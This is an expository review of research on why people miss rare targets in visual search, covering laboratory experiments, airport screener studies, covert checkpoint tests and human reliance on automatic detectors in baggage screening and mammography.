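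People seem to learn from experience when to stop searching. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters tracked each observer's gaze and added a target to the display without the observer noticing, to control how long it took to find one. When targets appeared after two seconds instead of four, observers looked at fewer items before giving up on an empty display. They gave up more than three seconds (25%) sooner than people who searched the same displays without the manipulation. The study did not vary prevalence, but it supports the idea that people have a quitting threshold and adjust it with experience.

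Observers would still miss some rare targets if they searched for longer. In *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015), Hout and colleagues showed some observers the objects in rapid succession, so that nobody could stop early. These observers still missed rare targets more often than common ones. In ordinary searches, observers sometimes looked directly at a rare target and failed to report it. Hout and colleagues regard these misses as failures of perception, although observers would also miss targets in this way if they required more evidence before reporting an item as a target.

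### Slips of the finger

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff of Duke University suspected that people had seen many of the targets they failed to report. They argued that after hundreds of "no" answers, people press the "no" key out of habit and realise a moment too late that they saw a target. They tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among up to 18 toys, birds, clothes and pieces of fruit. Half of the participants could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

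| Prevalence | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Misses made up 94% of the answers that participants reversed with the key. Participants without the key also seemed to notice some of their errors. They spent 161 milliseconds longer on the display after a missed rare target than on the one before it, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

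In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, even after people could correct themselves. The rise was not statistically significant, but only ten people were tested and each saw just 20 rare targets, so the data do not quite support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that prevalence has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves. The experiment does show that slips caused a large part of the effect in this task, in which the objects did not overlap and stood out against a white background.

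Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. They gave observers the same chance to correct themselves but used realistic baggage images, and observers still missed many of the rare targets. The two results probably differ because of the pictures. A hammer on a white background is easy to recognise at a glance, so someone who misses it may well realise the mistake at once. A searcher who never made out a knife beneath several other objects would not know there was a mistake to correct.

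Other experiments produced the effect without encouraging a habit of answering "no". O'Donnell and Wyble (2022), in *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, showed students four objects at a time and asked them to find items that passengers may not carry onto an aircraft. Half of the displays contained one, so "no" was correct only half the time. For some students, 90% of the targets were knives and 10% were gas cans. For the others, the proportions were reversed. Students found 94.7% of knives when knives were common and 83.8% when they were rare. For gas cans, the figures were 87.8% and 44.8%.

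Rarity reduced detection of gas cans much more than detection of knives, apparently because people do not think of gas cans as prohibited items. When O'Donnell and Wyble asked 44 other students to list things they could not take on board, 23 named knives and none named gas cans. The students who searched had only two seconds per display, so the exact figures may not apply to slower searches. Rarity also reduced detection of fireworks, which students seldom listed, more than detection of water bottles, which they often listed.

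The effect also occurs when the search is not divided into separate trials. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports an experiment in which people searched a continuous display for targets with an unusual colour or an unusual orientation. They missed more orientation targets in sessions where colour targets outnumbered orientation targets. They missed so few colour targets that the experiment could not show whether rarity affected those too.

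Habitual key presses therefore cause some errors but explain only part of the effect. An experiment that does not account for them may exaggerate how often people fail to see a rare target.

### Extremely rare items

Few experiments use a prevalence much below 1%, because the sessions would be too long. At 0.1%, a participant would have to search 20,000 displays to see 20 targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided the problem by analysing millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players inspect X-ray images of luggage for illegal items.

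The game had 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs describe the relation between frequency and detection as logarithmic, so a fall in frequency from 1% to 0.1% reduces detection about as much as a fall from 10% to 1%.

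These frequencies are for individual kinds of item, not for illegal items as a whole. A player who regularly finds guns has good reason to search carefully but can still overlook something that almost never appears. Mitroff points out that the same is true in medicine. Between 0.5% and 1% of routine mammograms show cancer, but any particular sign of cancer can be about ten times rarer.

The players differed from screeners in that they chose to play, had only a phone screen to look at, and faced no consequences outside the game for a miss. The more serious problem is that the game determined which items were rare. If some of those items were also small or hard to recognise, some misses that seem to result from rarity would actually result from the items' difficulty. O'Donnell and Wyble avoided this by making each item common for some students and rare for others, and they still found a large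 effect for gas cans. The phone data are good evidence that detection gets worse below 1%, but they don't justify using 27% as an estimate for real checkpoints.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published the largest meta-analysis of this research so far. It covers 62 comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding a letter T among Ls to reading medical images. Each comparison is between low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%).

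To combine such different tasks, Caruso and colleagues expressed each change as Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of standard deviation. They subtracted the value at low prevalence from the value at medium prevalence, so a negative g for the criterion means that people were stricter when targets were rare. The average was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). This is a very large effect for psychology, but it does not mean that c itself changed by 1.80. Sensitivity did not change reliably, with an average g of 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37).

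The size of the criterion shift varied a great deal between studies. Caruso and colleagues estimate that a new study could find a g anywhere between −3.50 and −0.10, which extends from an enormous shift to a negligible one. They looked for the reasons in 24 separate analyses, and two gave statistically significant results:

- The shift was larger by 0.97 in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right than in studies that gave no feedback (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86).
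- It grew by about 0.05 for every percentage point of difference between the two levels of prevalence.

The kind of image, the time limit and the observers' professional experience made no significant difference. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017) found smaller shifts with simulated baggage and larger ones with simple shapes, but it drew on only 13 publications and apparently did not account for several results coming from the same study. Feedback given only at the end of a block of trials also had no reliable effect, but all six estimates came from one publication.

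With 24 tests, about one should reach significance by chance. The feedback result is the less certain of the two because its interval almost reaches zero. It also comes from comparing different studies, and those with feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

There are also signs of publication bias. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, as one would expect if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation, and they argue that unpublished null results could hardly cancel out so large an effect. Their argument about null results is a good reason to believe the shift exists, but −1.80 could still be too large an estimate. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the original papers did not report enough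 data.

For screeners and drivers, the biggest gap in the evidence is at very low prevalence. Most of the studies used a prevalence of between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. Within the range they covered, the relation between prevalence and the criterion was roughly linear. If that line continued, a fall from 2% to 0.1% would add only about 0.1 to g, because prevalence would change by less than two percentage points. The ideal observer's criterion depends instead on the logarithm of the odds. At a d′ of 2.5, it would rise by 1.6 when prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, and by another 1.2 when it falls from 2% to 0.1%. The phone data support a pattern closer to the logarithmic one. Extending the straight line to real checkpoints would therefore probably greatly underestimate how often screeners miss extremely rare targets.

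### When a category widens as its members become rare

Some experiments have found the opposite effect. As targets became rarer, people identified a larger share of doubtful items as targets. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots whose colours ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As the proportion of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The same thing happened when people looked for threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change.

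Levari's participants, unlike those in the other set of experiments, never learned whether they were right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this explained the difference in results. Their participants judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and in each condition the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. When blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback, as in the usual low-prevalence effect, and more dots blue without it. In both conditions the criterion moved while d′ stayed much the same.

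Lyu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what observers can keep track of. Without feedback, observers know only their own answers. They notice that they are saying "no" more and more often, cannot be sure that blue dots have become scarce, and compensate by saying "yes" to doubtful ones. With feedback, they also learn of their mistakes, which are mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose an observer misjudges 15% of the dots of each kind. In 200 trials, the observer will learn of 15 misses and 15 false alarms at 50% prevalence, but 3 misses and 27 false alarms at 10% prevalence. Anyone who tries to correct this imbalance will say "yes" less often.

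A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave a similar result. However, participants who did the part with feedback first kept their strict criterion in the part without it, and their category did not widen. What people learn from feedback can evidently persist after the feedback ends, at least for the length of an experiment.

A single dot in the middle of a screen requires no search, so the quitting threshold does not affect these results. In a conference abstract, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) extends the comparison to searching for a T among Ls. With feedback, 106 participants missed more targets and gave up sooner at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Another 98 participants received no feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms when targets were less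 common. A prevalence of 20% is high compared with most of this research, so the result may not hold for rarer targets.

Caruso and colleagues review several other tasks in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback: comparing photographs of unfamiliar faces, looking for cancerous blood cells (among both novices and experts), and watching clips of road hazards. In the last two tasks, withholding feedback removed the shift towards a stricter criterion but did not reliably produce a shift towards a looser one. Withholding feedback therefore seems to weaken the usual effect more often than it widens the category.

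Fleck and Mitroff's experiment at first seems not to fit this pattern. They gave no feedback, yet misses rose from 10% to 31% among participants who could not correct their answers. But they also told participants on screen, before each set of trials, whether targets would be frequent or rare. Feedback probably matters largely because people learn from it how rare targets are, and they can learn the same thing from an announcement.

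### Feedback at work

In many laboratory studies, the computer marks every answer right or wrong, but radiologists and screeners seldom get such prompt and complete feedback. Caruso and colleagues infer that these experiments may overstate the low-prevalence effect in such jobs. The overstatement could be considerable if their estimate for feedback is right, because that estimate, 0.97, is more than half of the average shift.

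The inference has limits, because people at work can learn in other ways that targets are rare. A screener knows from training and from months of harmless bags that hardly anyone packs a bomb, and may expect the next bag to be harmless even without feedback. The participants in Cox's experiment could learn how rare targets were only from the displays.

The feedback screeners do get is also lopsided. The hand search can expose a false alarm almost at once, but a missed weapon may never be discovered. On Lyu and colleagues' explanation, regularly seeing false alarms but no misses should push people towards a stricter criterion. Little feedback could therefore do as much harm as full feedback if nearly all of it concerns false alarms. The laboratory studies have mostly compared feedback on every answer with no feedback, so they have largely not tested this possibility.

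## Studies and tests of working airport screeners

Most participants in the search experiments were students or other volunteers who had never worked at a checkpoint. Professional screeners might be less prone to overlook rare targets, because they have far more practice and far more reason to worry about a miss. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, but they grouped screeners with radiologists. Fewer studies have examined screeners alone, and these cover the effects of both rare targets and long watches.

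### Newly trained officers

Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 recruits to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for US checkpoints. The recruits had just finished training, and the experiment formed part of their final evaluation. They searched simulated bags for threats in five blocks:

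- In the first three blocks, no more than 5% of the bags contained a threat, and the officers received no feedback.
- In the fourth block, half of the bags contained a threat, and the officers learned after each bag whether they had been right.
- In the fifth block, threats were rare again.

The officers missed a larger share of threats in the first three blocks than in the fourth, when threats were common. In the fifth block they did better than at the start and their criterion was more lenient, so some of their readiness to report threats seems to have carried over from the fourth.

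Training had therefore not removed the low-prevalence effect, but the design makes its size hard to estimate. The fourth block added feedback as well as more threats, and officers who keep hearing about missed threats may become more willing to report threats for that reason alone. The officers had also had three blocks of practice by then.

Experienced staff at work differ from new recruits in an examination in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller. The recruits knew that they were being graded and that the test would include threats. They had no queue in front of them and had not spent months looking at harmless bags. Even their "rare" threats appeared in as many as one bag in 20, far more often than at a real checkpoint. These differences suggest that the effect could be larger at work. But experienced officers have had more practice at reading cluttered images, and those who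 cannot do the job may have left it. Mitroff, Biggs and colleagues (2012) report in a conference abstract, *Visual search at the airport*, that employed TSA officers were more accurate than other searchers however many items the display contained. The researchers took this as a sign that the officers were more diligent.

### An hour of screening with and without breaks

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) provide better evidence about experienced staff. They tested 71 professional screeners with an average of two years in the job, and varied both prevalence and time on task.

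In the study described in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023), each screener inspected images of cabin baggage for an hour in each of two sessions, three to five weeks apart. A gun, a knife or a home-made bomb appeared in one image in eight in one session and one in two in the other. Some screeners did the low-prevalence session first and others the high-prevalence session, so practice cannot explain the difference between the two conditions. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, while the other worked for the full hour without a break.

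When threats were rarer, screeners had lower hit and false-alarm rates, as they would with a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. They also spent less time on each image. Experienced professionals evidently show the low-prevalence effect too, even at a prevalence of 12.5%.

Neither group got worse at detecting threats over the hour. Sensitivity rose slightly between the first and second 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up or getting used to the test. Breaks made no difference to detection, though screeners who worked without them reported more distress afterwards.

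Between the first and second 20 minutes, the screeners' criterion became stricter when one image in eight contained a threat and more lenient when one in two did. It did not change after that. The researchers had told the screeners in advance how common threats would be, but the screeners adjusted fully only after experiencing that prevalence. Craig's theory of the vigilance decrement predicts this pattern. An experimenter who had run only the low-prevalence session would have seen the criterion become stricter over time and might have attributed the change to fatigue.

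The experiment could not rule out a small decline. To compare everyone on the same images, Buser scored only the first 24 images of each five-minute block. If threats were spread evenly, each screener saw about 12 scored threats per 20 minutes at the lower prevalence, or roughly 850 across all 71 screeners. A fall of two percentage points in the hit rate could easily go unnoticed in a sample that size.

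The same data help with a problem in measuring sensitivity. The usual formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally whether or not a threat is present. If that were true, a change of criterion would move z(H) and z(F) by the same amount. Among these screeners, z(H) moved by only about 0.65 for every 1.0 that z(F) moved, so a criterion strict enough to lower z(F) by 1.0 would raise the calculated d′ by 0.35 with no change in ability. Buser therefore recommends another measure, d<sub>a</sub>, which allows for the difference:

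d<sub>a</sub> = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the ratio just described, and when s is 1 the formula reduces to d′. Buser estimated s from the difference between the two prevalence conditions, assuming that prevalence changes only the criterion. The resulting d<sub>a</sub> is therefore not independent evidence that prevalence leaves ability unchanged. Its use to measure whether ability changes over time is better justified.

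Results may differ for longer watches. In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues (2007), professional screeners worked through four one-hour blocks. They had fewer hits and false alarms, and responded faster, in the later hours than in the first. The researchers found no fall in A′, their measure of sensitivity, which again suggests a stricter criterion. Because the study compared whole hours, it cannot show how quickly performance changed.

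### Time and workload at real checkpoints

Most evidence from screeners at work comes from threat image projection, software that inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images they see and records whether they catch them. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) describes the first study to use such data to examine time on task. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed an airport's records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. Overall, the hit rate did not change reliably with time, but when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

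Buser and colleagues then ran a four-month trial at an international airport, where screeners worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. They randomly assigned 22 screeners to work for up to 60 minutes at a time, with the option to stop sooner if they felt tired, and 19 to keep to the usual 20 minutes or so. The national aviation authorities allowed this on condition that the researchers monitored detection and stopped the trial at once if security was at risk.

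Screeners caught 85.5% of the fictional threats in the group with long sessions and 85.7% in the group with short ones. Within the long sessions, the effect of time again depended on workload. By the published coefficients, a typical screener around midday had a hit rate of about 87% at one standard deviation before the average time in a session, whatever the workload. At one standard deviation after the average, the hit rate was about 88% under a light workload, 85% under an average one and 81% under a heavy one. Only the fall under a heavy workload was statistically significant. Just 15% of the images came at that pace, so the effect on the airport's overall hit rate would have been less than one percentage point.

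The trial is weaker evidence about a full hour of screening than its design suggests. Long sessions lasted 35 minutes on average, and screeners who felt tired could leave, so those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones coping well. An airport that required everyone to stay for an hour might get worse results.

*Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, by Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024), uses a much larger sample, with two years of records from a European airport covering 1,482 screeners and about 642,000 fictional threats. The hit rate fell with time on task, and fell faster when the workload was heavy. The change was tiny, but statistically significant because there were so many observations. If the average hit rate was around 85%, as in the smaller trial, the coefficients imply a loss of about a third of a percentage point for each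 standard deviation of time on task, or somewhat less than half a point when the workload was heavy. Working in a remote room instead of at the noisy checkpoint had a larger effect, raising the hit rate by about 1.3 points. However, the analysis excluded sessions of more than 25 minutes, so it leaves out the period in which Meuter and Lacherez saw the steepest fall.

In all three studies, detection fell with time when screeners were busy, but the studies do not establish that a busy period causes the misses. Researchers measured workload by the number of images a screener got through per minute, and screeners partly set that pace themselves. Someone who starts to rush will process more images and miss more threats, and in the records this will look like the effect of a heavy workload. Latscha and colleagues had only a daily average for each screener, which makes cause and effect even harder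 to separate. An experiment that controlled the flow of bags would show whether a heavy workload causes screeners to miss more threats.

There is also no fixed pace at which performance begins to decline. Buser and colleagues' totals work out at roughly seven images a minute in the long sessions, which would have counted as a heavy workload at the airport Meuter and Lacherez studied. Both that rate and the rate that counted as heavy there are far below the 24 or so events a minute at which sensitivity falls in Parasuraman's theory, though a packed bag takes much more inspection than a flash or a tone. Screeners in Buser and colleagues' trial spent an average of 3.6 seconds on each image, so at seven images a minute they were examining bags for less than half of the time and presumably had many short pauses.

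As sessions went on, screeners in the trial also became slightly faster and sent fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues think this fits Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people doing inspection work save effort by speeding up and saying "no" more often. A simple theory of boredom fits less well, because it predicts the sharpest decline when there was little to do. But the records did not show which of the rejected bags were harmless, so the researchers had no false-alarm rate and could not separate a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. About 2% of images in the trial contained a fictional threat, and the low-prevalence effect also produces faster decisions and fewer reports, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished from the trial's results.

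In Buser and colleagues' model of the hit rate, differences between screeners accounted for about five times as much of the variation as time on task, workload, time of day and the date combined. An airport that wants to catch more threats would probably gain more from better selection and training than from shortening each session by a few minutes.

### Limits on screening time

European Union rules limit continuous screening of cabin-baggage images to 20 minutes, after which the screener must take a ten-minute break or move to a different task. Buser and colleagues write that the limit did not come from research on X-ray inspection and that people believe it came from vigilance experiments. Their source for this belief is a 2019 conversation with an airport security expert, so the rule's origin is uncertain.

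If the rule does rest on those experiments, 20 minutes is an odd choice, because a screener who behaved like one of Mackworth's observers would already have gone through much of the decline by then. The evidence suggests that screeners mostly do not behave that way. Buser and colleagues propose that regulators consider 30 or 40 minutes if trials at other airports give similar results. In a survey after the trial, 15 of the screeners put the ideal length at about 32 minutes on average and said the work became difficult after about 39.

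Airports have a practical interest in longer sessions, because screeners in remote rooms lose time walking to and from the checkpoint. This makes the results for busy periods important, though it is no reason to distrust the data. Meuter and Lacherez's figures suggest that extending sessions from 20 to 30 minutes could be harmless on a quiet afternoon but lead screeners to miss more threats during the morning rush. A limit that varied with the flow of bags would fit the evidence better than either fixed limit, although it would be harder to enforce.

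*Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) reports that officers in the United States worked at the X-ray for 30 minutes at a time and then spent about an hour away from it. The researchers, from Sandia National Laboratories, could not establish where the 30-minute limit came from, though people asked about it often cited the vigilance literature. Speed and colleagues doubted that this was the right model, since an officer can stop or reverse the belt after a lapse of attention. They also mention studies of TSA screening that remain restricted. Some found that performance fell over time, others that it rose or did not change.

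To get a firmer answer, Speed and colleagues planned to have about 240 officers from six airports search images for two hours without a break, and to score their performance over each five-minute interval. The plan shows that the TSA knew little at the time about whether its limit was a good one.

American officers also rotate through the other posts at the checkpoint, such as checking documents, running the body scanner and searching bags. Kudrick, Caggiano and Speed (2015), in *Human Factors within the Transportation Security Administration*, write that officers rotate at "somewhat regular intervals" to counter eye strain, fatigue and mind-wandering. They also point out that if everyone takes a turn at every post, some of the people reading X-ray images at any moment will be those who are worst at it. Because screeners differ so much in ability, this drawback could outweigh the benefit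 of having a rested screener.

### Covert tests

Governments also test checkpoints by sending people through with imitation weapons or explosives, without warning the staff. These tests have produced the most alarming figures about airport screening. In June 2015 ABC News reported that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, a failure rate of 96% that later accounts usually give as 95%. In 2017 ABC cited an unnamed source for a failure rate of roughly 80% in another round of tests. The department classified the detailed results of both rounds.

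John Roth, the department's inspector general, told Congress in 2015 that the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. Peter Neffenger, who became head of the TSA that summer, put much of the blame on a culture that had come to value speed over security. Pressure for speed encourages screeners to adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a threat. After the 2017 tests, the inspector general's office again identified weaknesses in equipment, procedures and screeners' performance.

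In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned the reliability of covert tests that TSA staff at airports had run, because screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests. By 2019 the GAO judged that the TSA had improved its methods, but it wanted the agency to base more of its tests on known risks. It also found that the TSA was slow to act on the results. Since 2015 the agency's testers had referred nine vulnerabilities to a formal process for fixing them, and by September 2018 the process had resolved none.

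The main difficulty with the 2015 figure is that it covers the entire checkpoint. A threat may be on a passenger's body or in a bag, and finding it can depend on a scanner, an X-ray machine, the rules for deciding what to search, and the officer who searches. A failure at any of these points counts as a failure of the checkpoint. The small number of attempts matters less, because if the 70 attempts were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably lie between 88% and 98%.

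A checkpoint can have a very high failure rate even when its staff are careful and competent, because the equipment may not give them a usable image. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the equipment gives a usable image of a particular item only one time in ten, and that an officer recognises the item in nine out of ten usable images. The checkpoint will detect 9% of such items and miss 91%. An officer who never made a mistake would raise detection only to 10%.

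The testers also know how the system works and can aim at its weaknesses, as a well-informed attacker would. This is a sensible way to look for vulnerabilities, but the tests are not a representative sample of the threats that screeners might face. The second round may simply have been easier than the first, so the drop from 96% to about 80% does not show that checkpoints improved between 2015 and 2017.

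The public figures are not broken down by time on watch or threat prevalence, so they cannot be used to measure the vigilance decrement or the low-prevalence effect. They also omit the false-alarm rate, so they cannot be used to separate the officers' sensitivity from their criterion.

Some writers nevertheless treat the 2015 result as a fact about human attention. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a research paper on rare targets, gives highest miss rates of 95% for baggage screeners and 30% for radiologists, as if the two were comparable. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* suggests a different possible factor behind the figure, people's tendency to overlook a second target after finding a first. Either kind of error may have contributed to the failures, but the published figure doesn't show how much.

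By contrast, screeners in the airport studies caught between 81% and 94% of fictional threats, even late in a session and under a heavy workload. Those rates may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, since the images come from a stored library and, according to research that Buser cites, about a third of them look unrealistic. The rates do at least measure how often screeners detect a threat that is on the screen.

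An airport can learn something about individual screeners from covert tests if it records who was on duty and what they did. Buser used such records from a European airport to check whether screeners' results with fictional threats predicted their results with real objects. She concluded that fictional threats can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect threats at work if each screener has seen about 100 of them.

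## Experiments with automatic detectors: false alarms, missed targets and over-trust

At many checkpoints, explosives detection software analyses the X-ray image alongside the screener and draws a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre, reports that in most countries a flagged bag goes straight to a second officer for a further search. In some countries, the screener first examines the framed area and decides whether the alarm is real. These screeners have to judge the software's work as well as the bag, and a driver who supervises a partially automated car is in a similar position.

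A detector also splits the bags into two streams with different prevalence. Suppose that 1% of bags contain an explosive, and that the detector flags 75% of those and 9% of the harmless ones. About 8% of the flagged bags will contain an explosive, so most alarms will be false. Only about 0.3% of the unflagged bags will contain one, so the detector will be right about nearly all of them.

Software that removes the least suspicious cases before a person sees the rest also raises prevalence, though sometimes not by much. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe estimates that removing half of all screening mammograms would raise the prevalence of cancer in the remainder from about 0.4% to only 0.8%. He wonders whether radiologists would still behave as if cancer had become much more common.

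### Compliance and reliance

Researchers define compliance as acting on a machine's alarm, and reliance as taking the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong. In experiments, they measure compliance as the share of alarms after which a person reports a target, and reliance as the share of trials without an alarm in which the person reports no target.

People who have heard many false alarms may start to ignore alarms, including real ones. This failure of compliance is called the cry-wolf effect. Too much reliance leads to a different error, in which a person who has stopped checking properly misses a target that the machine also missed. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, explain that this happens mainly with detectors that have a high hit rate, because their misses are rare and so easier to overlook. Automation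 complacency is the broader term for checking an automatic system less because it has usually been right.

A detector, like a person, has a criterion, and changing it reduces one of the two problems while worsening the other. A lenient criterion causes more false alarms, which weaken compliance, while a strict one makes the alarms more believable but leaves more explosives for the person to find unaided. Only a detector with a higher d′ can reduce both problems. Designers usually accept extra false alarms to avoid misses.

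### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated cabin bags, using three simulated detectors. CASRA gives the results:

| Detector's hit rate | Detector's false-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were real | Share of alarms after which screeners reported a target |
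|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The detectors with hit rates of 86% and 60% were equally good at telling explosives from harmless objects (d′ of about 1.9) and differed only in their criterion. The detector with a hit rate of 21% was worse at this, with a d′ of about 0.8. Compliance nevertheless followed the positive predictive value rather than d′.

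A perfect screener would also produce the close match between the last two columns, so the match doesn't show that false alarms led screeners to dismiss real ones. Someone who accepted every real alarm and rejected every false one would report a target after 30% of alarms when 30% were real, and after 50% when half were. The real alarms alone provide better evidence. With the detector that had a 20% false-alarm rate, screeners dismissed about half of the real alarms on the explosives that were hardest to recognise, and they would have caught more of these explosives by obeying the detector.

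The screeners accepted more of the real alarms than of the false ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. Because they cleared most of the false alarms, they sent about as many harmless bags for a further search with this detector as with the two that raised a quarter as many false alarms. This benefits an airport, because following every alarm would have meant searching one harmless bag in five.

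The effect could be stronger at real checkpoints. The published rates imply that 8% or 9% of the images in the experiment contained explosives. CASRA puts the figure for real checkpoints at 1% to 2%, even counting fictional threats and covert tests. At that prevalence, only about 4% to 8% of the alarms from a detector with the same 86% hit rate and 20% false-alarm rate would be real. Newer scanners raise fewer false alarms, which should help.

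Screeners also dismiss more real alarms when they find it hard to judge the image for themselves. In their 2022 experiment, Huegli and colleagues analysed results from 98 professional screeners, who each inspected 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The detector flagged 12 of these 16, along with 34 harmless images, so about a quarter of its alarms were real. One group inspected easier images with the detector, another inspected harder images with it, and a third inspected the easier images without it.

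Screeners dismissed 42% of the real alarms on the easier images and 54% on the harder ones. They accepted only 13% and 8% of the false alarms, respectively. These figures and the screeners' performance on unflagged bombs imply that screener and detector together found about 54% of the bombs in the easier images and 39% in the harder ones, although the detector alone had flagged 75%. Huegli and colleagues therefore recommend a further search of every flagged bag, even when the screener thinks the alarm is false.

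They also asked the screeners how much they trusted the detector, but the answers did not correlate significantly with compliance or reliance. What people say about their trust in a machine, including what drivers say about their cars, may therefore be a poor guide to how closely they check it.

### Threats the detector missed

In the same experiment, screeners missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in the easier images and 82% in the harder ones. Huegli and colleagues conclude that the screeners relied too much on the absence of an alarm.

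The figures do not quite establish this. On the easier images, screeners without a detector found significantly fewer bombs than those with one, so they must have missed at least nearly half of the bombs. The 60% miss rate for unflagged bombs is not far above that. No group saw the harder images without the detector, so the 82% miss rate could be largely due to how hard the bombs were to see. Each screener also had only four unflagged bombs to find.

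A later experiment gave a more encouraging result. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed the searches of 99 screeners aided by a detector with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false-alarm rate. The screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs, depending on the group. Even if they found every bomb that the detector flagged, they must also have found at least 60% of the bombs it missed.

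Trained screeners usually recognise the kind of bombs used in this experiment, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2022 results. Bombs also appeared in 12% of the images, compared with about 4% in 2022. A detector's failure to raise an alarm seems to do the most harm when people cannot easily spot the mistake themselves.

For some screeners, the detector's false alarms sometimes framed a harmless object in a bag that had a gun or a knife elsewhere in it. Their miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher than that of screeners whose false alarms appeared only on harmless bags. They may have examined the framed object, correctly decided that the alarm was false and then stopped searching.

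Huegli and colleagues argue that their screeners cannot have been complacent, because they distinguished real alarms from false ones and knew that the detector was often wrong (only 48 of its 80 alarms were correct). But this is evidence about compliance, which is how people respond to alarms. A person can doubt every alarm and still assume that a bag without one is safe. The number of unflagged bombs that the screeners found is better evidence against complacency.

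### Computer cues in searches for rare cancers

Experiments with mammograms offer a clearer comparison between aided and unaided searches. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, studies rare targets by asking students without medical training to look for cancers that researchers have added to normal mammograms. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), 4% of the images contained a cancer. Other experiments from Kunar's group add computer cues that mark suspicious areas.

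People miss fewer cancers when a computer cue marks them correctly, so an accurate computer can offset part of the low-prevalence effect. *The message matters* reviews this work and reports that when the computer marks the wrong place or nothing at all, people miss more cancers than they would without it. This comparison with unaided search is better evidence of over-reliance than a high miss rate alone. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* adds that the harm is greatest when the cue appears with the image, before the person has had a chance to search.

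Experienced professionals are affected too. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. But they correctly cleared more of the 14 harmless cases that the AI wrongly flagged, a median of 39% with AI compared with 21% without it.

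Both changes mean that the readers reported fewer cancers in the second round. The usual interpretation is that experienced readers handle false alarms well but become less vigilant when the software flags nothing. A stricter criterion for reporting cancer would also produce both changes. Every reader used the AI second, so a general shift between the rounds could explain part of the result. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that the readers had little experience with AI and the study used software from only one company. With long use, readers might learn where the software fails, or they might check less.

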